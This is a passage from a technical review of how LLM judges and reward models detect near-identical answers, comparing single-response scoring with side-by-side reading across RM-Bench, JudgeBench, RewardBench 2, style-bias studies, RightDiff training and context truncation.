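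That is close to what happened. The solution got a 1 or a 2 in 17 of its 20 groups, and the reported average implies that its other three ratings averaged at least 6. Buvanesh and colleagues don't say which solutions were in those three groups, so the match may be a coincidence. The calculation is still a reason to read more than two solutions at once when a shared error is likely.

Checking solutions separately can sometimes identify a correct one when many others share the same error, even though the verifier never sees two solutions that disagree. On one AIME problem in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the same wrong answer and only one was right. The verifier accepted the right solution in 98% of checks and solutions with the common wrong answer in 36%. A random pair of solutions would have included the right one only 1% of the time.

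A verifier may also share the errors of the solutions it reads, especially if it wrote them. When Buvanesh and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-4B with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge of Qwen's solutions, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT and from 57.0% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench-v6. GPT-OSS-20B's greater capability could explain the gain by itself. But Gemma-4-E4B, which had about the same bias as Qwen on LiveCodeBench-v6, made different mistakes. Of all pairs, Gemma correctly ranked 7.7% that Qwen got wrong or tied, and Qwen correctly ranked 6.2% that Gemma did not.

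## Benchmarks built from near-identical answers

Solutions that a model samples for the same problem usually differ in many places. Several benchmarks instead aim for pairs in which a single small fault makes one answer worse. The benchmarks vary a lot in how similar the paired answers are, and on most of them, models that read one response at a time have the best published scores.

### RewardBench's code and maths pairs

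Of these, RewardBench's 984 code pairs are the most like the Suez answers. They come from HumanEvalPack, which has 164 programming problems in each of six languages. Lambert and colleagues note that the correct program and the buggy one often differ by one or two tokens.

Separate code and maths scores for the two matched LLaMA-3-8B models show where the joint model's 8.3-point lead on Reasoning came from.

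| Reasoning pairs | Number | Scalar model | Joint model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 984 | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Maths | 447 | 77.9% | 94.9% |

The whole gain came from maths. On code, the scalar model got 935 pairs right and the joint model got 931. This is the best matched evidence on near-identical text, and it shows no benefit from joint reading. Both models did well, but each still made about 50 errors, so joint reading had some room to help.

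The maths pairs are a poor test of subtle differences because they set human solutions against wrong ones from a version of GPT-4. The scores suggest that some models do well by distinguishing human from machine writing. A reward model with only 1.4 billion parameters got 95.1% of the maths pairs right but averaged 60% on code, while GPT-4 Turbo got 67.3% on maths and 98% on code. Another small reward model got just 4.3% on maths. A model that couldn't tell right from wrong should score about 50%, so this one must have consistently preferred something about the machine-written solutions. The joint LLaMA model's 17-point lead on maths may therefore come partly from detecting whether a human or a machine wrote each solution.

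Most of Chat Hard doesn't test small discrepancies either. Of its 456 pairs, 319 come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test set designed to fool language-model judges. In the largest group, the wrong answer responds to a closely related instruction, and in another, it responds to a similar instruction written by GPT-4. The wrong answer can therefore be a good answer to a slightly different question. An evaluator can catch this by comparing the answer with the prompt, which a scalar reward model already reads. Even so, Starling-RM-34B, a scalar model, got 91.0% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs right but only 31.3% of those built from related instructions.

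### One wrong word

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to test whether preference models can detect small errors without being swayed by style. Their opening example is a one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. They scored three versions of the explanation with URM-LLaMa-3-8B, which reads one response at a time.

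| Answer | Correct? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attributes the cat's state to quantum superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
| The same sentence, with "entanglement" instead of "superposition" | No | 4.47 |
| The wrong sentence, with an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | No | 4.66 |

The model ranks the first two answers correctly, but a lead of 0.01 gives a Bradley-Terry probability of only about 50.2%. The extra clause changed the score about 20 times as much as the wrong word did. This is the scorer that "barely reacts" in the earlier calculation, though it may have had the evidence to detect the error. Both versions go on to describe the cat as alive and dead at once, which is what superposition means, so the wrong word contradicts the description that follows it.

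Few of the benchmark's pairs are this close:

| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o's answer | The answer after GPT-4o was induced to add factual errors |
| Maths | 529 | A GPT-4o solution with the right result | Another GPT-4o solution, with a wrong result |
| Code | 228 | A GPT-4o program that passes its tests | Another GPT-4o program, which fails |
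| Safety | 441 | A suitable reply or refusal | A needless refusal or a harmful reply |

(The paper gives the number of chat prompts as 183 in one place and 129 in another. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) puts the whole benchmark at 1,327 prompts, which fits 129.)

Only the chat pairs, about a tenth of the prompts, start from an answer and an altered copy of it. In the maths and code pairs, the same model wrote both answers, which removes the main flaw of RewardBench's maths pairs, but the answers are separate attempts and can differ in almost every line. The right and wrong answers in these pairs have nearly the same average length. In chat, adding errors lengthened the detailed plain-text answers from an average of 351 tokens to 406. The two answers in each safety pair have different aims, and for the harmful prompts the wrong answer also comes from a different model.

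### Nine comparisons for each prompt

To separate content from style, Liu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each answer. Every right and wrong answer comes in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown such as headings and lists. Pairing each right version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons.

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, formatted |
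| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Right: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right: detailed, formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each the average over the three cells with that label. A model that prefers long, formatted text does well on the easy comparisons, where the right answer has the more elaborate style, but picks the wrong answer on the hard ones, where the style difference is reversed. The overall score is the average over the four domains.

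The figure people often quote from the paper, 46.6%, is the hard accuracy of one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall score in 2024. Its easy accuracy was 89.0% and its normal accuracy 74.7%. A simple model shows how much style mattered. Suppose being right raises a score by Δ on average and the more elaborate style raises it by τ. The right answer's average lead is then

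easy: Δ + τ, normal: Δ, hard: Δ - τ

If the errors are normally distributed, the 2024 figures imply that τ was about as large as Δ, meaning that style counted for roughly as much as correctness.

That has changed. The best model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scores 97.6% on easy comparisons, 96.9% on normal ones and 93.5% on hard ones. By the same rough calculation, style now counts for about an eighth as much as correctness for this model. The model is still a scalar reward model with eight billion parameters, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

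Normal accuracy is more relevant to detecting subtle differences than hard accuracy because it compares answers in the same style, though hard accuracy has attracted most of the attention. A model could improve on the hard comparisons just by giving less weight to formatting, without getting better at finding errors.

### JudgeBench and RewardBench 2

JudgeBench takes its pairs from difficult tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding with checkable answers, including MMLU-Pro, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench. In each pair, one response is correct and the other is not. The two responses do not have to share their wording, so a pair can be hard to judge without being near-identical. The pairs are difficult mostly because the judge has to work out which answer is right.

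*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them questions from real users that earlier benchmarks had not used. In five of the six domains, the evaluator has to find the one right answer among four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The answers come from 20 models and some human writers, so authorship and wording can vary within a set.

The 475 factuality prompts are the most relevant. Malik and colleagues produced some of the wrong answers by telling models to make subtle factual errors. They then had two language models check each answer independently and kept only the answers on which both agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but also removes answers whose errors only one checker noticed. If both missed an error, the faulty answer would count as accurate. The subset therefore probably contains too few of the errors that are hardest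 to spot.

A best-of-four test suits a scalar model, which scores each answer once and picks the highest. A model that reads two responses together must compare six pairs, or twelve with order swaps, and then combine the results by some rule. Even a pairwise model that preferred the right answer in 90% of comparisons, with independent errors, would prefer it to all three others only 73% of the time. The results can also be circular, with no clear winner.

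The sixth domain, Ties, fits pairwise models even less well. It contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." Part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If red scores 5.0, green 4.6 and brown 3.0, the gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4, so the model passes. Checking this requires a score for each answer, which a pairwise verdict doesn't provide.

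*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports no RewardBench 2 scores for pairwise models. Those models are excluded because they accept only two responses, but judges that can read more responses together can take the test. In *Beyond Rubrics*, judges receive all four answers in one input, in shuffled order, and choose the best, though the study omits the 102 Ties prompts. Malik and colleagues tried generative judges both ways, reading the four answers together and rating each separately, but their main results give only the better score for each judge, so they can't show which way of reading worked better.

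### Independent scorers at the top

The table lists some of the strongest published results for each way of reading. CE-RM-4B is a generative judge that rates one response at a time. The last four models compare two responses.

| Model | Responses read at once | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, extended data | 1 | 96.0% | 83.4% | 86.5% |
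| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 1 | 92.8% | 80.0% | 84.1% |
| CE-RM-4B, average of four ratings | 1 | 83.2% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| CE-RM-4B, one rating | 1 | 79.8% | 73.7% | 74.6% |
| RM-R1, 32B | 2 | 83.9% | - | - |
| RRM-32B | 2 | 82.8% | 75.1% | - |
| J1-Llama-70B | 2 | 82.7% | 60.0% | - |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 2 | - | 86.2% | - |

The Skywork models date from July 2025, but *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) still calls their resistance to style on RM-Bench state of the art. The joint judges are mostly from 2025, and the strongest general models of late 2026 are missing. Including those models would probably raise the joint scores, especially on problems that a judge can solve itself.

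JudgeBench's results by domain suggest that extended reasoning helps more with coding and reasoning questions than with knowledge questions. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 100% on coding and 89.8% on reasoning, compared with 85.7% and 78.6% for the best Skywork model. On knowledge questions, the Skywork model led by 79.9% to 67.5%. A model can work out what a program does by reasoning at length, but it can't work out a fact, such as the Suez date, if it never learned it.

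On RM-Bench, an eight-billion-parameter model that reads one response at a time can beat much larger judges that read both together, so joint reading is not necessary for high accuracy on these tests. But the same model might do even better if it could read both, so these results don't show that a second response is useless.

Joint reading also helped build the Skywork models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, and the extended version also uses some of the discarded pairs with their labels reversed. People checked some of the labels. For many others, language models read both responses, presented in random order, and chose the better one. The reward model scores responses separately, but it learned partly from joint comparisons, as did monoELECTRA, a search ranker that scores one passage at a time.

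Those joint verdicts were not enough by themselves. In a test on an early version of the data, filtering pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3.

Another of their tests showed human annotators both responses in all three conditions but varied what else they had. With only the conversation as context, their labels raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when they also had notes on what each task required, and 74.2 when they had search engines, AI assistants and a way to run code as well. Most of the gain therefore came from giving annotators better ways to decide which response was right.

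### What CE-RM gains without a second response

Hu and colleagues built CE-RM-4B for reinforcement learning. The model first writes evaluation criteria from the prompt alone. It then scores each response separately against those criteria, from 0 to 10 in half-point steps.

CE-RM therefore judges every response to a prompt by the same criteria. A joint comparison also applies one standard to both responses, so CE-RM gets some of that benefit without reading them together. Before training their own model, Hu and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-Max. Its RM-Bench accuracy was 79.8% with direct scoring, 81.5% when it wrote new criteria for each response, and 83.0% when it used one set of criteria for all the responses to a prompt.

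Ties account for some of what remains. Averaging four ratings raised CE-RM-4B's accuracy by 3.4 points on RM-Bench but by only 1.0 point on RewardBench. Hu and colleagues explain that the gains are largest on benchmarks whose scoring doesn't handle ties explicitly. This fits the earlier finding that coarse scores make independent judges look worse at detecting differences than they are.

### Why the rankings can't settle the question

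Models on these leaderboards differ in much more than how many responses they read at once. The next table compares only models that score each response independently, so none of the gains come from joint reading.

| Main change | Model | RM-Bench before | RM-Bench after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 million training pairs instead of 40,500 | Scalar, Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 82.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as the base instead of Qwen3-8B | Scalar, 26 million pairs | 82.6% | 92.8% |
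| A more flexible way of turning token vectors into a score | Scalar, Qwen3-8B, 40,500 pairs | 67.3% | 71.1% |
| Four ratings instead of one | CE-RM-4B | 79.8% | 83.2% |

The results with 40,500 pairs come from *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026). In the first row, both the training methods and the data differ. AdaJudge adds some layers to a scalar model and combines three summaries of the response: the last token's vector, the average of all the vectors, and a weighted average that can concentrate on a few tokens. The weighted average could help an independent scorer pick out a single wrong word. Just replacing the last token's vector with the average raised a Qwen3-4B model's score on JudgeBench's coding pairs from 61.9% to 81.0%.

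How much weight each training pair gets matters too. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a scalar model based on Gemma 2 9B on a public preference dataset, and its hard accuracy on RM-Bench was only 42.4%, so the weak results of 2024 are still easy to reproduce with ordinary data. Reweighting the same pairs raised hard accuracy to 56.6% but lowered easy accuracy by 14 points.

These effects range from 3 to 15 points. In the matched experiments on reward models, joint reading improved average accuracy by about 2 to 11 points, so these effects could easily mask a gain of that size on a leaderboard, or produce one where joint reading had contributed nothing.

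J1-Llama allows a slightly fairer comparison, because Hu and colleagues list joint and independent versions of the same size, trained on the same amount of data. On PPE Correctness, another test with checkable answers, the joint version led by 59.2% to 53.8% with eight billion parameters and by 72.9% to 65.0% with 70 billion. On JudgeBench, the larger versions tied at 60.0%, and the smaller joint version lost by 42.0% to 57.7%, scoring below the 50% expected from guessing. The joint judge probably had to choose correctly with the answers in both orders, a requirement that doesn't affect an independent scorer.

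The result can even reverse depending on the baseline. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *RIGHTDIFF* that a joint judge based on Qwen3-8B scores 76.1% on RM-Bench, 6.5 points below Skywork's scalar model with the same base and 5.0 points above AdaJudge's. Their judge was trained on about 55,000 comparisons, far fewer than Skywork's and somewhat more than AdaJudge's, and it also writes out its reasoning. A direct test would train a joint model on Skywork's 26 million pairs, starting from the same Llama model that Skywork used, and compare it with Skywork's scalar model on pairs that differ in a single fact.

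## When side-by-side reading favours the wrong difference

Reading two responses together exposes every difference between them, including those that shouldn't affect the verdict. Suppose the Suez answer with the wrong year, 1896, also has a more confident tone, a few extra sentences and neat headings. A judge that reads both answers sees that error alongside several differences in style.

### How style can outweigh a fact

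Suppose a judge that scores the answers separately takes 0.3 off the wrong answer for its date and adds 0.2 for its confident style. The right answer, 1869, wins by 0.1. If joint reading doubled both effects, it would win by 0.2. The right answer loses only if joint reading strengthens the effect of style more than the effect of the date. For example, if the style effect doubles and the date effect stays the same, the right answer loses by 0.1.

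This could easily happen. Differences in tone and length appear throughout the text, and a judge can detect them without outside knowledge. The date is a single detail, and the judge has to know which year is right. A judge that isn't sure about the year has to rely mostly on style.

Separate scoring can also look more resistant to style than it is, because whole-number scores can be too coarse to reflect either a confident tone or a wrong date. A fair test therefore has to show that separate scores resist the style and still reflect the fault.

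Swapping the order of the responses can't correct a preference for style, because the style moves with the response. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that order swaps even lowered accuracy on LLMBar by 4 to 13 points, because they discarded correct verdicts.

### Polished answers that miss the instruction

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) compared judging responses separately with judging them together, using two kinds of pairs. The adversarial set is the 319 LLMBar pairs, in which the worse response looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction. The ordinary set is 1,131 human judgements of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The table also includes their remedy, PREPAIR.

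| Judge | Adversarial, separate | Adversarial, joint | Adversarial, PREPAIR | Ordinary, separate | Ordinary, joint | Ordinary, PREPAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.5% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

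(The table omits Llama-3.1-8B, for which the paper has two different joint accuracies on the adversarial set, 48.6% and 61.4%.)

Joint reading lowered accuracy on the adversarial pairs for every judge in the table and raised it on the ordinary ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy of 36.1% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must often have preferred the worse response because that response was more polished. The drop on adversarial pairs shrinks as the judges improve, and for GPT-4o it is only six pairs out of 319.

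Ties probably exaggerate the gain from joint reading on MT-Bench, where the separate scores were whole numbers. Jeong and colleagues also tested 358 ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench using probability-weighted scores, which avoid most ties, and joint reading still led by 3.6 to 12.3 points. They scored the adversarial pairs the same way, so coarse scores don't explain why separate scoring did better on those pairs.

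In 64 of 100 explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote before reaching a wrong joint verdict, it correctly described the flaw in the response it went on to choose. A judge can therefore recognise a fault and still give it too little weight. However, the prompt asked for the weaknesses of both responses, so GPT-3.5 had to list something, and a weakness it listed may not have influenced the verdict.

PREPAIR has the judge analyse each response without seeing the other, then read both responses and both analyses and pick a winner. In one adversarial pair, the instruction is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One response lists many applications, and the other describes a robotic vacuum cleaner. GPT-3.5 preferred the list for its breadth when it compared the two directly. When it first analysed the list alone, it noted that the instruction was to give a single example, and it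 then chose the vacuum cleaner.

To check whether the separation matters, Jeong and colleagues also had judges write the same two analyses with both responses in view. On the adversarial pairs, GPT-3.5 scored 37.6% this way, against 54.2% with PREPAIR, and GPT-4o mini scored 68.7% against 78.1%. GPT-4o scored 86.2% both ways. For the weaker judges, seeing the other response distorted even an analysis meant to cover only one. PREPAIR barely beats plain separate scoring on these pairs, and does slightly worse with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But it keeps most of the benefit of joint reading on ordinary pairs.

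Unlike the wrong Suez date, the faults in these pairs usually show up when a judge checks a single response against its prompt.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, deliberately changed style using three distractor features, which might appeal to a judge but are irrelevant to the criterion it is supposed to apply. The features were assertiveness, prolixity (dense and elaborate language) and sycophancy (an overly agreeable tone).

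For MT-Bench, the researchers first recorded which response in each pair a judge preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the rejected response to add one distractor, with instructions to change only the tone and keep every number and any factual mistakes. A verdict counted as flipped if the judge now preferred the rewritten response. The joint judges read each pair in both orders, and the separate judges scored each response from 1 to 7.

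| Judge | Verdicts flipped, separate | Verdicts flipped, joint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, about 35% of the joint verdicts flipped, compared with 9% of the separate ones. The larger models were no more resistant overall. All three distractors had about the same effect.

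Some of the joint flips may not be mistakes. MT-Bench questions are open-ended, so o3-mini could have improved a response by rewriting it. Some close verdicts might also flip after any rewrite, and a neutral paraphrase would have shown how many.

The second experiment avoids the first of these problems. Tripathi and colleagues adapted 400 prompts that each contain a question and three formatting rules, such as a required number of paragraphs. A program can check whether a response obeys the rules. When both responses obeyed all three and differed only in style, the separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. The joint judges called a tie in only 2% to 7%, although their prompt allowed ties and told them to assess only the formatting rules.

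Frequent ties are correct here, but a judge that detected no differences would tie just as often. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also wrote responses that broke one, two or three of the rules, and made those responses more assertive. The accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B fell sharply when they judged responses together, especially when the response broke only one or two rules, but stayed about the same when they scored each response separately. This is better evidence than the flip rates because it shows that separate scoring still detected the broken rules despite the assertive style. As with LLMBar, however, the judge could find the fault by comparing one response with its prompt.

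They also made answers from the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive. Those chatbots then climbed sharply in the rankings under joint comparison but moved much less under separate scoring.

### Newer judges

GPT-4o's small gap on LLMBar suggests that better judges might not have this problem. The closest test on newer models, *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, uses speech. It had judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare two spoken sentences with the same meaning, one more richly worded. The five judges that could compare clips preferred the richer sentence 71% of the time on average, counting a tie as half, while human listeners preferred it 55% of the time. Length alone doesn't explain this, because on average the judges didn't favour the plainer sentence when silence or repetition made it longer.

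Responses with richer wording did not consistently score higher when judged separately. But some of the scales were too coarse to register small differences, so this doesn't prove that separate judging gave style the proper weight. The written explanations rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict, so they were little help in spotting the problem.

For text, *Judging the Judges* found that formatting bias was more serious than people usually assume. Four of the judges it tested preferred Markdown more often than people did. It recommends removing formatting differences before judging, or telling the judge to ignore them.

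Separate scoring is arguably more vulnerable than side-by-side reading. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a judge that recognises its own formatting habits in a response may raise its marks for accuracy, depth and clarity together. The paper proposes that the judge instead compare the two responses on each of five qualities, with the response that wins most of them winning overall. This makes it harder for one attractive feature to decide the result, but it also gives accuracy only one vote in five. A response with a wrong date could lose that vote and still win overall because its better prose wins three others.

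In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the disagreement between joint judges comes from weighting attributes differently. They had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. (This figure excludes two judges with severe position bias.) In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans, although all of them found the same plan more specific.

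Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute verdicts but fitted new weights for them to reference labels. Average accuracy on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain came from RM-Bench, where obvious style differences made the labels easy to predict. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 4.0 points.

Factual accuracy was an exception to the general agreement. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more accurate only 64.2% of the time, not far above the chance level of 50%. Better weights would help a judge that has the right Suez date but gives it too little importance, but not a judge that has the date wrong.

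### How RightDiff sorts the differences

RightDiff, which Chen and colleagues introduced in November 2026, trains a joint judge to decide which differences matter before it picks a winner. A difference is material if it affects factual correctness, the validity of the reasoning or an explicit requirement in the prompt. Differences in length, wording and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for something specific. With the two Suez answers, the judge would work as follows:

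1. It lists up to six differences and quotes both answers for each. One answer gives 1869 and the other 1896. The second is also longer and more confident.
2. It marks the date as material, and the length and tone as immaterial.
3. It turns the material differences into criteria that don't give away the answer. "States the correct opening year" is allowed, but "gives 1869" is not.
4. It compares the answers on each criterion, weighs the results and names a winner.

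The judge writes all of this in one response. The procedure stops the confident tone from becoming a criterion, but at the fourth step the judge still has to know when the canal opened.

A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote the training examples, using a separate prompt for each step. None of the prompts included the correct verdict. The prompt for writing the criteria included the list of differences but not the responses, which made it harder for the model to produce criteria that justified a first impression. Chen and colleagues discarded examples that reached the wrong verdict or contained inaccurate quotations, then trained the smaller judge on 50,000 of the remaining examples.

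While comparing the responses on each criterion, the larger model was told not to add facts that the responses don't contain or work out the reference answer itself. This instruction fits the Suez pair badly, because only outside knowledge can settle the date.

Next came reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that the judge sometimes got wrong. For each pair, the material differences and criteria from the larger model serve as reference evidence. Another Qwen model matches the judge's points to this evidence one to one and scores each match from 0 to 1. The reward is

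R = R_out × R_align

where R_out is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and R_align is the sum of the match scores divided by the number of reference points. If there are two reference points and the judge's matches score 1 and 0.5, a correct verdict earns 0.75. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the reasons.

### What the ablation isolates

Chen and colleagues trained several versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge with parts of the reward changed or removed. They measured spurious correctness, which counts correct verdicts whose stated reasons don't match the reference evidence. *R-Align* (2026), which introduced the measure, found that judges with high spurious correctness harm the chatbots trained with them.

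| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness | Differences listed per pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written examples only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Then reward for the verdict alone | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Then verdict and evidence rewards added together | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| Then full reward, without a limit on points | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% | 8.1 |
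| Then full reward | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% | 3.3 |

Rewarding the judge only for its verdict raised its RewardBench score by 1.2 points but lowered its score on RM-Bench, which sets style against correctness, by 1.7. Spurious correctness nearly doubled. The judge seems to have learned shortcuts that work on ordinary pairs but fail when the worse answer is better presented. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) similarly found that training on verdicts alone lowered the consistency of a judge's reasons by 4.0% on one test and 7.1% on another, and that the judge gave more generic or stylistic reasons.

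The full version beats the verdict-only version by 4.3 points on RM-Bench because it was rewarded for finding the differences that matter. Joint reading can't explain the lead, since every judge in the table reads both responses and follows the same four steps.

The fall in spurious correctness is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy. The full version was trained to match evidence written by a larger Qwen model, so it should match such evidence better. Human labels helped filter out that model's wrong verdicts, but they don't show that its reasons were right. The same problem affects a second test, on HelpSteer3 pairs where human annotators had agreed on the winner. The full version recovered 79.6% of the reference evidence and the verdict-only version 54.1%, but Qwen3.7-Max had written that evidence. Accuracy against the human verdicts is a more independent comparison, and the gap there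 is much smaller, with 77.7% for the full version and 75.1% for the verdict-only version.

The full version scored 73.1% on RM-Bench's chat pairs, which are the most like the Suez pair. That was the best result among the models Chen and colleagues compared, but the model still got more than a quarter of the comparisons wrong. They didn't publish separate ablation results for these pairs.

### Learning from pairs and judging alone

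Chen and colleagues leave independent scoring to future work, so their results don't show whether RightDiff's judge still needs the second response once it has learned what matters. One could test this by training an independent judge on the same criteria and verdicts and having it score each response alone, because the main criteria must be ones that a reader could apply to a single response.

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that experiment. The researchers start with single responses labelled yes or no on one criterion, such as whether the response contains a hallucination. For each, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a counterpart that should get the opposite label but otherwise stay as similar as possible. DeepSeek-R1 checks the pair in both orders, and the researchers keep the pair only if both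 verdicts fit the labels. Qwen3-8B trains on the single responses and the pairs together, but reads one response at a time when in use.

The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two labels.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average of six criteria | Hallucination | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.5 | 88.7 | 78.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 | 90.8 | 81.6 |
| Single responses only | 87.9 | 94.9 | 94.5 |
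| Both | 90.4 | 99.6 | 97.7 |

Adding the pairs to the training data improved the judge on all six criteria, even though it saw only one response at a time during testing. Contrasts between similar responses can therefore teach an independent judge which differences matter. Training on pairs alone hardly helped, so the judge also needed training on single responses.

The pairs also added new text to the training data. The comparison doesn't include a judge trained on the same new responses one at a time, each with its own label, so it's unclear how much of the 2.5-point gain came from the side-by-side contrast and how much from more examples close to the boundary between right and wrong.

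## Context length and truncation

Every judge has a limit on how many tokens it can read at once. If the limit is L tokens and the prompt takes up p, a scalar reward model, which reads one response at a time, can read L - p tokens of each response. A joint model has to divide that space among the responses, so a pairwise model can read only (L - p)/2 tokens of each, and a model that reads four responses together can read only (L - p)/4.

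### How much of each response fits

The table gives the limits of four joint models from earlier sections, in tokens.

| Model | Prompt or query | Each candidate | Whole input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| duoBERT | 62 | 223 | 512 |
| PairRanker | 128 | 128 | 384 |
| PairRM | 1,224 | 412 | 2,048 |
| You Only Judge Once | No fixed share | No fixed share | 24,576 (in training) |

LLM-Blender lists PairRM's limits as 1,224 tokens for the prompt and 412 for each response. Suppose the prompt uses its full limit, and two responses are identical except at token 500, where one gives the year 1869 and the other 1896. PairRM receives only the first 412 tokens of each response, so it compares two copies of the same text. Any preference in a single run can come only from the order of the responses, and combining both orders gives an exact tie. A scalar model with the same 2,048-token window would have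 824 tokens for each response, enough to include the year.

If the responses are 1,000 tokens long and the difference is equally likely to be anywhere in them, truncation would leave it in PairRM's input 41.2% of the time and in the scalar model's 82.4% of the time. Even if both models were always right when the difference was in their input, and right half the time when it wasn't, PairRM's accuracy would be 70.6% and the scalar model's 91.2%.

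This example depends on a very long prompt. LLM-Blender's code for a later release of PairRM divides the space left by the prompt equally between the two responses. A 100-token prompt leaves 974 tokens per response, and truncation removes a date at token 500 only if the prompt is longer than about 1,050 tokens. Sample code for another LLM-Blender variant raises the limits to 2,030 tokens for the prompt and 670 for each response. With PairRanker's limit of 128 tokens, though, even the 200-word Suez answers would lose much of their text.

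duoBERT's limit affected fewer than 1% of passages because search passages are short, averaging 55 words in MS MARCO, and Nogueira and colleagues didn't have to shorten any for monoBERT. A 200-word chatbot answer could already exceed duoBERT's 223 tokens.

### Where to cut

When two responses don't fit in the context window, the developer must decide what to remove. *PairReranker* (2022), which introduced PairRM's forerunner, cuts each part of the input to a set length before joining the parts. Hugging Face's *Padding and truncation* describes other rules, which remove tokens from the longer text until the pair fits, or shorten only the first text or only the second. A developer could also shorten both by the same proportion.

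Suppose there is room for 1,000 tokens, and the first response has 900 tokens and the second 300.

| Rule | First response keeps | Second response keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal limits of 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Shorten the longer text first | 700 | 300 |
| Shorten both by the same proportion | 750 | 250 |
| Shorten only the second | 900 | 100 |

Equal limits leave 200 tokens unused. The first two rules keep the short response whole but make the long one look unfinished. The last rule penalises whichever response comes second, which could look like position bias in the results.

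Truncation can also create false differences between near-identical responses. Suppose both Suez answers share 800 tokens, but one has an extra 40-token sentence near the start. With equal limits of 500 tokens, the shorter answer keeps 500 tokens of the shared text and the longer one keeps 460. The longer answer then seems to lack the last 40 tokens of the shorter one, although both full answers contain them. Shortening both by the same proportion still leaves a mismatch of about 16 tokens.

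Cutting the middle keeps the beginning and the end, which helps when a maths solution gives its result in the last line. It also keeps the endings aligned when one response has extra text near the start, because the final part is measured from the end. But if a 2,000-token response had to be cut to 412 tokens, keeping the first and last 206 would still lose a date at token 500. None of these rules depends on where the responses differ.

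### What the extra attention costs

Attention compares tokens in pairs, so its cost grows with the square of the input length. For a 500-token prompt and two 2,000-token responses, the number of token pairs in each attention operation is:

| Method | Calculation | Token pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two separate runs | 2 × 2,500² | 12.5 million |
| One joint run | 4,500² | 20.25 million |
| Joint runs in both orders | 2 × 4,500² | 40.5 million |

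A left-to-right model needs about half as many in every row, so the ratios stay the same. These counts are for one pair, and a tournament multiplies them by the number of pairs it compares.

A long shared prompt reverses the comparison between the first two rows. With a prompt of p tokens and responses of r tokens, one joint run needs fewer token pairs when

(p + 2r)² < 2(p + r)²

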